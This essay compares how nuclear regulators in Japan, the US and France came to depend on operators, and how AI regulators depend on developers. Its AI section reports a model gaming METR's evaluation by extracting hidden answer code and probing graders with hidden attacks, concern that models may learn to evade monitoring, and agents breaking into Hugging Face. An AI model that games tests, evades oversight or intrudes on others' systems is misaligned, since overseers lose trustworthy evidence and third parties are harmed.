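The claim that the failure was uniquely Japanese is also unconvincing. Kurokawa and Ninomiya themselves wrote that groupthink and collusion can develop in many parts of the world. They took the term "groupthink", the pressure to conform that leads a close-knit group to rationalise bad decisions, from the American psychologist Irving Janis. American bank regulators before the crash of 2007–2008 and the NRC at Davis-Besse also tended to favour the companies they oversaw, and neither worked under Japanese employment customs. Lifetime employment may have made dissent riskier in Japan, but a regulator anywhere can know less than the companies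 it oversees and have past approvals to defend.

### The seven recommendations

The inquiry made seven recommendations:

1. Parliament should set up a permanent committee to supervise the nuclear regulator.
2. The government should overhaul its crisis management and define who is responsible for what in an emergency.
3. The government should monitor residents' health and contamination over the long term, and help people rebuild their lives.
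4. Parliament and the government should watch the utilities more closely and prevent them from putting improper pressure on regulators.
5. A new regulator should be independent, transparent, expert and able to keep reforming itself.
6. Parliament should rewrite nuclear law to put public health and safety first, and make backfitting the normal rule.
7. Parliament should create independent commissions to investigate unanswered questions, including what caused the accident and how to decommission the plant.

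The fifth recommendation responds most directly to the finding of capture. It would make the regulator independent of operators, politicians and the parts of government that promote nuclear power. The regulator would keep minutes of its negotiations with all three and normally publish them. Parliament would choose the regulator's leadership from a shortlist drawn up by an outside body. These measures would make private bargaining much harder and leave the kind of record that NISA did not keep on tsunamis.

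To build expertise, the inquiry wanted the new agency to recruit and train specialists to an international standard, exchange staff with other countries and take advice from foreign experts. It also proposed a "no-return rule", without exceptions, for the agency's staff. Officials who joined from a ministry could not return to it, so their careers would no longer depend on people who promoted nuclear power. Such a rule gives staff a reason to learn the subject, but it could also deter good candidates who do not want to commit permanently to a small agency.

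The recommendations on independence and expertise depend on each other. The inquiry called for excluding utilities and other interested parties from the regulator's decision-making, including its advisory committees. Until the regulator had trained enough specialists, this exclusion would deprive it of some of the people who knew the plants best. It could still demand data from operators, but it would need staff who could tell whether the data were complete.

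Parliament's committee would hear regularly from the regulator, interested parties and scholars, with help from experts independent of the operators and the government. This would make the regulator answer to someone outside the ministries, but it is in tension with the report's call for independence from politics. Members of parliament may have power plants in their districts or supporters in the industry, and they could use the committee to put pressure on a strict regulator rather than to question a lax one. Publishing the committee's evidence would help outsiders see which it was doing.

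The sixth recommendation addresses the shared fear of new standards. If every new rule automatically applied to existing plants, regulators might avoid writing any that would force a plant to close. The inquiry therefore wanted the law to define when an old reactor must shut down and when a second-best measure is acceptable. A regulator could then raise its standards without having to fail every older plant.

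The first and seventh recommendations, and part of the fourth, depended on parliament. The cabinet must by law report to parliament each year on its response to the inquiry, but by 2018 the lower house had called the inquiry's members to only one hearing, according to Kurokawa and Ninomiya. The lower house's special committee on nuclear issues appointed an advisory board in 2017, chaired by Kurokawa.

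## How nuclear regulators build expertise of their own

A regulator with the specialists the Diet inquiry wanted would still get most of its information from operators, so it would need ways to check it.

| Check | What it can reveal | What the regulator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Read the operator's analysis and ask questions | Gaps and unsupported assumptions | Staff who know the subject |
| Repeat the calculation with another model | Errors in the operator's reasoning | Modelling specialists and tested software |
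| Watch a test or inspect the equipment | False or missing facts | Inspectors with access to the plant |
| Run a new experiment | Mistakes that the industry and the regulator share | A laboratory, and often several years |

No agency can do all of this for every submission. Experiments are usually the slowest and most expensive check, but few other checks are likely to correct a mistake that everyone makes. American regulators lacked the experiments they needed in the early 1970s, when they had to decide whether a reactor's most important safety system would work.

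### The dispute over emergency core cooling

If a large pipe breaks, a reactor loses its cooling water, and the emergency core cooling system has to replace it before the fuel overheats. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had licensed reactors largely on calculations that these systems would work. But in small tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, steam pressure held back the emergency water, and most of it flowed out through the break. The test equipment was much smaller and simpler than a real reactor, so a real system might still work, but nobody had run a test large enough to show this.

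The AEC held hearings between January 1972 and July 1973 on what operators should have to prove about their emergency core cooling systems. According to *No Undue Risk*, an official NRC history, press reports alleged that the AEC had harassed employees who argued for strict standards and had stopped research that cast doubt on the systems. The history does not settle whether the allegations were true, but it acknowledges that safety research had to compete for money with the AEC's more popular work on developing reactors, and that the staff struggled to write well-supported criteria because they lacked important research results.

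The AEC's December 1973 criteria were strict enough that some manufacturers had to make significant changes to their fuel, and one utility closed an old plant instead of modifying it. The AEC's dual role had not produced a weak rule, but it had left the agency unable to show convincingly that the rule was right.

Congress split the AEC in 1974 and gave regulation to the new NRC. The law also required the NRC to have a research office, so that safety research would no longer compete with reactor development inside the same agency. The separation was incomplete because the NRC has no large laboratories of its own. It pays for much of its research at national laboratories owned by the Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power.

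In December 1978, larger tests in Idaho began simulating major pipe breaks with nuclear fuel, using a small working reactor. The fuel stayed cooler than the models had predicted. In 1988 the NRC drew on a decade of such research to let operators replace some of the cautious assumptions of 1973 with more realistic calculations, provided they accounted for the uncertainty. Because the research was independent, the NRC could defend the lighter rule without relying on the manufacturers' claims.

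### The Three Mile Island inquiries

The NRC and the industry had concentrated on large pipe breaks and so neglected slow leaks, which were more likely. At Three Mile Island in March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water slowly escaped. The plant's staff misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

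The Three Mile Island accident closely resembled a September 1977 incident at Davis-Besse, which happened at low power and caused no damage. After that incident, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which made both reactors, warned colleagues that operators needed clearer instructions, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, spent months trying to get his agency to take the Davis-Besse incident seriously. He put his concerns to two commissioners six days before the accident.

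President Jimmy Carter's inquiry, chaired by Dartmouth College president John Kemeny, reported in October 1979 that the NRC could not ensure an acceptable level of safety with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes. It found that the agency was preoccupied with equipment and with licensing new plants, paid too little attention to the people running reactors, and had no systematic way to learn from their experience. The inquiry recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept the commissioners but gave their chairman more authority.

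The NRC also hired a lawyer, Mitchell Rogovin, to lead an investigation of its own. In his report, published in January 1980, he largely blamed poor management and doubted that the agency, as then organised, could run an adequate safety programme for operating plants. Neither group of investigators thought that hiring more engineers would be enough. The NRC had employed someone who recognised the danger, but it had no office responsible for finding patterns in plants' incidents and no reliable way to get his warning to people who could act.

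The NRC set up an office in 1979 to analyse operating experience separately from the staff who licensed plants. It closed that office 20 years later and gave most of its work to the research office.

### How a confirmatory analysis works

NRC staff cannot recalculate everything an operator submits, so they pick the parts where a mistake would matter most or the safety margin is small. A confirmatory analysis of a reactor accident usually involves these steps:

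1. The staff obtain the plant's dimensions, materials, power level and equipment settings from the operator.
2. They or their contractors build a model of the plant in the NRC's own software. One program, TRACE, simulates the flow of water and steam through a reactor, and another, MELCOR, simulates what happens after fuel begins to melt.
3. They check that the software can reproduce relevant experiments.
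4. They run the accident, vary the most uncertain assumptions and compare the results with the operator's.
5. If the results differ significantly, they ask the operator to explain the difference, supply more evidence or change the design.

Agreement is reassuring only up to a point, because both models may depend on the same plant data and the same old experiments.

In 2006 and 2007, the NRC used this kind of analysis in a dispute over cracked welds. Workers at the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas had found signs of cracks in welds on the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of a reactor's cooling water. Operators expected a cracked weld to leak before it broke, which would give them time to shut down. But these cracks ran along the circumference of the welds, and calculations for the NRC suggested that such a crack might break a pipe with little or no warning.

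Nine other plants planned to inspect or repair similar welds in the spring of 2008. The NRC wanted them to do it by the end of 2007 unless the industry could show that waiting was safe. The industry responded with a more detailed model that let cracks grow into realistic shapes instead of keeping a simple one. The NRC's contractors developed their own version and compared the results. In both analyses, the welds would leak early enough for operators to respond, and in September 2007 the NRC agreed to the spring dates.

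The NRC changed its decision twice because of its own calculations, first to demand earlier inspections and then to allow the later ones. The industry got the dates it wanted, as FirstEnergy nearly did at Davis-Besse in 2001, but this time the NRC had tested the argument for waiting. Both models could still have been wrong if the nine plants already had larger cracks than the analysts assumed.

### The NRC's loss of staff

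This work depends on people who know which assumptions to question, and the NRC has recently lost many of them. According to GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, the agency lost about 500 more people than it hired between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion piece that defends the agency's recent changes, gives more of GAO's figures: staff numbers fell from 2,957 to 2,477, annual attrition rose from 7.6% to 12.4% in the 2025 financial year, and the NRC dismissed only four people.

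Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59. "The people that we've lost are the very senior, most experienced folks," he said, and he expected interns and fellows to replace them. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that the White House had proposed cutting another 196 full-time posts, or 7%, in the 2027 financial year. The proposal would also cut funding by 24.2% for the NRC's Inspector General, whose office had uncovered many of the agency's mistakes at Davis-Besse and San Onofre.

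The commissioners disagreed about how much this matters. According to EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*, the chairman, Ho Nieh, said more efficient procedures had saved the equivalent of about 30 full-time staff in licensing and 40 in oversight. Commissioner Douglas Weaver said the agency was changing how it licensed reactors, not just asking fewer people to do the same work faster. The NRC approved construction of its first BWRX-300, a small reactor, in 14 months, four months ahead of schedule. Most of the people GAO interviewed were not worried about safety or delays, according to Freedom Bunker.

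Crowell replied that the NRC was meeting its deadlines while handling roughly one advanced reactor application at a time. He expected more trouble when several arrived together, and doubted that the agency had the right skills to review some of the new technologies. Finishing a review early does not show whether the reviewers would have caught a subtle error. Reviewing a light-water reactor is also little evidence that the agency could judge one cooled by molten salt.

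The ADVANCE Act of 2024 gave the NRC ways to compete for specialists by letting it hire people directly, pay them more flexibly and award bonuses. GAO found that by July 2026 the agency had spent only $335,000 on performance bonuses for 18 people and had not used the other two powers. Officials wanted to finish a planning tool that would identify the skills they needed first, but they had delayed it several times. The NRC could therefore have cut posts before it knew what knowledge it lacked. Hiring had recovered by the spring of 2026, though, when more people joined the agency than left.

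The November 2026 rule on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards would also reduce outside scrutiny of the NRC's research. The NRC, which regulates more than 90 reactors, expects all the changes to the committee's work to save only about $390,000 a year, The Vanguard USA reports.

### Reusing data from other departments

An agency with fewer specialists can save effort by using tests that another part of the government has already run. On 22 October 2026, the NRC announced its rule on reusing data from the Energy and Defense Departments' demonstration reactors, according to Defense Daily's *NRC Finalizes DoE, Pentagon-Authorized Reactor Regulatory Path*. The rule could benefit companies in the Army's Janus programme, which in August awarded five of them up to $2.2 billion to build and run very small reactors at military sites.

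ExecutiveGov explains that applicants must identify any differences between the demonstration reactor and the commercial plant that could affect safety, including design, location and natural hazards. These differences matter because a demonstration may run briefly at a remote site, while a commercial reactor may run for decades near a town. On 23 November the NRC published voluntary guidance to help applicants match their earlier results to its requirements, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

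Supporters of the rule, including the Heritage Foundation and the reactor companies Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, called the existing routes slow and expensive. Critics said some of the data might be classified, which would keep outside experts from checking it. They also said the two departments accept different levels of risk than the NRC allows at commercial plants and have different requirements for containing radioactivity. The NRC replied that "nothing in this rule allows the NRC to forego an independent review", as FedScoop reported.

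At the May hearing, Nieh said that if the Department of Energy had tested a new fuel, the NRC would not repeat the test but would examine how the results met its requirements. This is sensible because a fuel test can take years and few reactors can carry one out. But NRC staff who only review results are more likely to catch an unjustified conclusion than a faulty measurement. According to FedScoop, Nieh did not answer directly when senators asked how the agency would assess the validity of the other departments' data.

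The source of the data also matters. In the dispute over emergency cooling, critics distrusted safety research by an agency that promoted nuclear power, a role the Department of Energy has inherited. In 2025, the head of the administration's cost-cutting team at the NRC reportedly said the agency was expected to "rubberstamp" designs the department had approved. Stein describes the reaction in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* and argues that the NRC was never completely independent of the rest of the government and does not need to be, as long as it has the authority and capacity to do its job. The rule preserves the NRC's authority, but staff losses could reduce its capacity. If the NRC kept enough fuel specialists, it could send them to observe the department's tests and ask for the raw data, which would answer much of the objection without repeating the tests.

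### France's separate institute

For more than 20 years, France kept a technical institute separate from its nuclear regulator. The Institute for Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN), created in 2002, employed about 1,700 people to study reactors, run experiments and assess operators' safety cases. Only the government and the Nuclear Safety Authority (ASN) could license a plant or order one to shut down. ASN had about 500 staff and asked the institute for several hundred opinions a year.

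The institute's opinions could be expensive for operators. At the Flamanville 3 reactor in Normandy, eight steam-pipe welds did not meet the required quality and were very hard to reach. The operator, Électricité de France, wanted to justify leaving them in place. IRSN recommended repairing them, and in June 2019 ASN told the company to do so before starting the reactor. The company then raised its estimate of the plant's cost by €1.5 billion, to €12.4 billion.

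In February 2023 the government proposed to merge the two bodies, a year after President Emmanuel Macron announced plans for at least six new reactors. IRSN's staff went on strike, and the National Assembly rejected the first attempt that March. Parliament passed a new bill in 2024, and the combined Authority for Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection (ASNR) opened on 1 January 2025.

The government argued that a single authority would decide faster, use scarce specialists better and respond more clearly in an emergency. Merged organisations are also normal elsewhere. The NRC, for example, has its researchers, reviewers and decision-makers in one organisation. Opponents replied that IRSN's experts could say what the evidence showed without considering whether a decision would be unpopular or delay a reactor. The institute published its opinions under its own name, so outsiders could compare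 its advice with ASN's decision and ask about any difference. Opponents feared that managers in a merged authority might settle such differences before outsiders knew of them.

Parliament accepted part of this objection. The law requires the new authority to distinguish between those who assess a case and those who decide it, and to publish expert findings, but it leaves much of the detail to the authority's own rules. The separation will be weaker if the same managers control the experts' promotions and help draft the decisions. Having separate bodies also had drawbacks, since each needed its own managers and ASN had to know enough to ask the institute the right questions.

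The merger of France's nuclear regulator with its expert institute does not by itself bring the regulator closer to operators. In the United States, experts and decision-makers both work for the NRC. After Fukushima, its staff recommended filtered vents and its commissioners rejected the idea, but the public could see the disagreement because the agency published both positions. The best evidence of independence from operators at ASNR, the merged French agency, will be whether it continues to publish expert findings that its decision-makers did not follow.

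### Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority

Japan moved its technical experts into the regulator a decade before France did. The NRA has five commissioners and is attached to the environment ministry, not the economy ministry. On 1 March 2014 it absorbed the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), a technical body of about 400 people that had supported NISA. The merger roughly doubled the NRA's staff.

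JNES brought modelling and inspection skills, but it had not always worked independently. Late in 2011, Japanese newspapers reported that its inspectors had based some inspection documents on drafts from the companies they were inspecting. Moving these inspectors to a new employer would not in itself change how they worked. Most of the NRA's first staff also came from NISA.

Parliament did give the NRA much stronger powers. The agency can apply new requirements to existing plants and stop a reactor that does not meet them. It issued its first full set of requirements in July 2013, and every reactor had to pass a review against them before restarting. It has also enforced deadlines for later additions. In March 2020, Kyushu Electric had to shut down Sendai Unit 1, the first reactor to restart under the new rules, because the company had not finished a backup control facility for use after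 a terrorist attack.

In November 2024 the NRA formally rejected an application for the first time, because Japan Atomic Power had failed to rule out an active fault beneath Unit 2 of its Tsuruga plant. The company had to show that the site was safe, so the NRA could reject the application without proving that the fault was active. Putting the burden of proof on the operator partly makes up for the regulator knowing less than the operator does, but it gives less protection against false data, as the NRA discovered at Hamaoka.

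The law also includes a weaker version of the Diet inquiry's no-return rule. It bars NRA staff from transferring to government offices that promote nuclear power, although it allowed exceptions for the first five years. Officials can still return to other parts of the economy ministry.

The NRA's rules on openness are a clearer break with the past. The agency streams its commissioners' meetings and most of its formal reviews of operators' applications. At least two officials must attend any private meeting with an operator, and the agency publishes a list of participants, a summary and the documents used.

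But the rules did not cover talks with other ministries in the same way. In December 2022 the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, which opposes nuclear power, revealed that NRA officials had met privately with economy ministry officials to discuss letting reactors run for more than 60 years. The NRA acknowledged that seven such meetings took place before its commissioners formally took up the subject. It denied that the ministry had influenced its position, and in 2023 it extended its disclosure rules to cover meetings with the ministry's nuclear officials.

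### Cosmetic changes?

Kurokawa and Ninomiya judged in 2018 that Japan's changes were cosmetic. A team of foreign regulators organised by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had been considerably more positive when it examined the NRA in January 2016. The team praised the NRA's independence and transparency, and how quickly it had turned the lessons of the accident into requirements. It also told the NRA to recruit and train more capable staff, and said the law gave inspectors too little freedom.

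In response to criticism of its inspections, Japan's parliament changed the law in 2017. Since April 2020, NRA inspectors have been able to go anywhere in a plant at any time, instead of mostly following a fixed schedule. The new system draws heavily on the NRC's Reactor Oversight Process, and some Japanese inspectors trained in the United States.

There is reason for some caution about the reviewers' praise. The IAEA sends such teams at the host government's invitation, and they spend about two weeks comparing the regulator's laws and procedures with international standards. A similar team visited Japan in 2007 and concluded that NISA was effectively independent of the ministry's nuclear promotion office. The Fukushima accident in 2011 showed that this independence had meant little in practice. Reviewers may also be reluctant to embarrass fellow regulators.

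Kurokawa, who was judging the response to his own recommendations, had good reason to complain about parliament. But "cosmetic" is too strong a word for the reform of the regulator, which kept reactors shut for years at great cost to their owners. The Sendai shutdown and the Tsuruga rejection, both after 2018, also support the view that the reform was more than cosmetic. The regulator's private meetings with the economy ministry show that his suspicion of the old relationships had some basis.

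### "Homework" and ATENA

A strict regulator can also make operators depend on it. The ten-year review that ends with Suzuki's chapter criticised what it called "homework" regulation, in which operators do what the NRA tells them and nothing more. Such operators have little reason to look for dangers the NRA has not mentioned, especially if reporting one might lead to another costly requirement and a longer review.

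This reverses the problem Japan had before 2011. The rules are now binding, but the regulator has to think of every hazard itself. Even with excellent specialists, the NRA could miss a weakness that a maintenance worker would quickly notice.

The industry responded by creating the Atomic Energy Association (ATENA) in July 2018. Its members include the utilities and reactor manufacturers. Like NEI in the United States, it works out common technical positions, discusses them with the regulator and writes guidance for its members. It was meant to help the industry raise safety on its own initiative. It also meant companies no longer had to argue each technical point with the NRA alone.

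ATENA could give the NRA better information and bring improvements sooner than a new regulation would. It could also become a more expert version of the utilities' federation, which lobbied NISA against binding rules. The NRA is better placed to resist such lobbying than NISA was, because it holds many discussions with ATENA in public and can impose a requirement if the industry's proposal is too weak.

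One early case concerned software errors in digital safety systems. After studying the problem, the NRA decided in 2020 not to write a new requirement immediately. It let operators add protection voluntarily under ATENA's guidance and said it would follow their progress. Whether this works better than Japan's earlier voluntary measures against severe accidents will depend largely on whether the NRA keeps checking what operators have installed.

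## Where AI regulators depend on developers

Governments have only recently begun to regulate AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Commission could not enforce its rules for these models until August 2026, and researchers still disagree about how to measure the dangers the models pose. Lawmakers have therefore told developers to follow good practice as it stands at the time, much of which comes from the developers themselves.

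### Laws that refer to current practice

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", the most capable models, whose failures could harm the public on a large scale. *Article 55* requires these companies to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. The article does not list the tests or set a pass mark.

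The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI*, published in July 2025, supplies more detail. It is voluntary, and a developer can comply with the act in another way. In its safety chapter, signatories accept that they will often need methods that are "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The Code applies the same standard to elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do. Testers might give the model more computing time, better software tools or extra training. If they do this badly, a dangerous model can look harmless. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared this requirement with the testing that eight developers had reported.

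The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) applies its main duties to "large frontier developers". According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), these are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ computing operations. The Act requires each of them to publish a safety framework describing how it approaches incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". This provision does not require a company to adopt any particular practice.

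Such open wording makes sense because tests of AI models go out of date quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that models master, within months, tests that researchers had expected to stay difficult for years. If a legislature wrote today's tests into a statute, it would probably have to amend the statute before anyone could enforce it. Another solution is to let an agency write and update the standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) calls for any federal law to give agencies that power.

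### The circularity problem

If developers produce most of the methods for evaluating their models, their practice helps define what the law requires of them. To judge whether a company properly tested a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, a regulator might compare the company's tests with the best available, which may come from two or three rivals. If all of these companies have overlooked the same danger, they may all still comply with the law. A company that publishes a much better test could also raise the standard it has to meet, which gives it some reason to keep the test to itself.

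This problem is milder in the EU than in California. The Code's glossary defines best practice as whatever the providers of these models accept as best, but defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology that goes beyond best practice. The Commission could therefore hold a company to a method that a university had developed and no company used, whereas under SB 53 the relevant consensus is the industry's. The Commission also appointed independent experts, rather than the industry, to lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, according to a statement by the chapter's chairs that the Commission published with the Code.

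Even an independent organisation may start from what companies already do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a template for developers to adapt. It draws mainly on the Code, but also on SB 53 and METR's own summary of existing company policies. METR does not consider the draft to be state of the art, but if many companies adopted it, practices that began in a few companies' policies could become the industry consensus that SB 53 refers to.

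Researchers outside AI companies also contribute important testing methods. METR developed one of the best-known measures of what AI agents can do, and Princeton researchers created CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published research. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. The share of all testing that relies on such work is hard to estimate because companies keep many of their internal tests private.

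Developers retain more control over how the results are interpreted. OpenAI describes outside testing as open-ended work in which teams apply their own methods, but treats it as a supplement to evaluations under its own Preparedness Framework, which defines the capability levels at which OpenAI must add safeguards. In September 2026 the company also published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives a company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

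### A measurement that depends on cheating

Evaluating a model well requires good evidence as well as a good method. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June and tried to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. OpenAI supplied the finished model, a version without its usual safeguards, and the model's unedited written reasoning.

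The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. In others it hid attacks in its intermediate submissions to find out what the final tests would check. The estimate changed enormously depending on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
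|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest. The interval in the middle row runs from less than two days of work to nearly six years, assuming 2,000 working hours a year. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

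After its own measurement failed, METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It relied partly on the long-term trend in AI progress and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but METR depended on the developer for some of its evidence and for the threshold.

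METR also drew some reassurance from the cheating. The model misbehaved openly and OpenAI's monitoring caught it, so METR thought the company would probably catch more serious misbehaviour too. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. An outside evaluator cannot distinguish a better-behaved model from one that is better at hiding its misbehaviour just by testing it before release. METR argued that telling them apart would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

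### Terms of publication

OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR said the review changed none of its conclusions, and that it understood the review was meant to protect confidential information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

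In an earlier review, METR (2025) assessed how OpenAI had tested gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, and recommended clearer criteria for the company's danger thresholds. METR's description of OpenAI's response compared the company's published paper with a draft, but OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it regarded drafts as confidential. The removal did not change METR's conclusions, but readers lost a way to see how OpenAI had revised its paper.

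Evaluators need developers' cooperation for most of this work. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations published since 2023. METR carried out 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which Chinese companies had released for anyone to download. METR accepts no payment for evaluations, but companies give it access and free use of their models. An evaluator that offended a company could lose both, even if donors funded it well.

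### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Some of the most important evidence exists only inside AI companies. If AI systems take over AI research, progress could accelerate beyond regulators' ability to respond. Anthropic argued in its June 2026 article *When AI builds itself* that public tests cannot measure this and that the evidence has to come from developers.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that its Claude models "lead" under human supervision. The share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings. Using a model may be the only practical way to classify so much work, but an outsider would need the underlying records, and preferably human ratings of a sample, to know whether the work changed or only how Claude rates it. Claude might also overrate its own contribution.

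Outside reviewers have found weaknesses when Anthropic gave them access. METR (2026) received non-public material to review the company's February risk report, which argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR thought the report did not adequately support that conclusion and criticised its analytical rigor. By Anthropic's next report, in August, the company's best tests of automated research no longer distinguished between models because the models did too well on them, according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that one of its filters for chemical and biological dangers had a gap that the company had not noticed for 11 months. The public learned of the gap because Anthropic found it and chose to report it.

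Even when a company lets outsiders in, there can be too much evidence for them to review themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they spent only six days on site and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. The investigators acknowledged that these agents had much worse judgment than human researchers and often missed key details.

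### The UK institute

The UK AI Security Institute tests models before release, but no British law requires developers to provide their models. In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch. It named the UK institute and its American counterpart among the organisations it worked with, and said it reports assessors' findings in its own documentation "where possible and relevant".

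The institute can do valuable work on these terms, and companies have reasons to want that work, including the government's knowledge of national security threats. But the developer decides which version to share and how long before launch to share it. If the developer shared nothing, the institute would have to wait for the public release and test the model like any other customer, without the internal access needed to examine its safeguards.

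### The European Commission's powers

The EU has given its regulator much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the sequence:

1. Under Article 91, the Commission asks a provider for documents and other information that show whether it complies.
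2. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code.
3. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information that month. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler, who wrote it, is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. One set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

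Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mondaq describes requests to model providers under Article 91 as legally binding. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that does not comply. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules are less strict when the AI Office investigates finished AI systems. Companies can then decline a simple request, although the office can fine them for a misleading reply.

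The EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. It had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). This is the clearest case so far of an AI regulator refusing to rely only on what developers chose to provide.

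The act may not cover every incident, though. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether it applies to models that companies are still testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. If courts accept the narrower reading, the Commission could lack authority over a company's internal models until something had gone wrong.

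The Commission is also trying to reduce its dependence on companies' own tests. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission was building secure facilities in September to examine the most advanced models itself, in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser and can consult a panel of outside scientists that includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI.

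Appendix 3.5 of the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also requires signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate their models, with some exceptions, but the signatories choose and hire these evaluators.

### Staff

Neither European body has a large technical staff for this work. In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff, including engineers, lawyers, economists and administrators. They also promote AI research and its use in industry, which leaves far fewer than 125 people to examine the most advanced models. The UK institute reported more than 100 technical staff that year, so it may have had more people able to test a model than the AI Office, although only the AI Office can order a company to cooperate.

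Staff numbers alone are a poor measure of a regulator's ability. A small team could check a few important claims thoroughly, and the AI Office can hire outside experts. But it would have to compete with developers for them, and some of the best-qualified experts already work with the companies it would ask them to investigate.

### American states and private auditors

American states have mostly avoided creating large technical agencies. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek penalties when a company violates the law, but the state has no agency that tests models before release.

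Other measures would rely on private auditors. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits starting in 2028, so nobody can yet judge how well they work. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have helped a developer defend itself against some lawsuits. A related bill, AB 1405, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

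Audits could give the public evidence when a state has no staff to collect it. But if the law refers to industry practice, an auditor, like a regulator, will have to judge a company by the industry's own standard. An auditor that wants to be hired again may also hesitate to fail its client.

The states can still sue developers, as California did with OpenAI in November 2026. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records, but usually only after the events in dispute.

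### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Later that month, the largest American developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House that encouraged them to work with outside auditors. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported that nobody had settled who should pay the evaluators, what they could see or to whom they would report.

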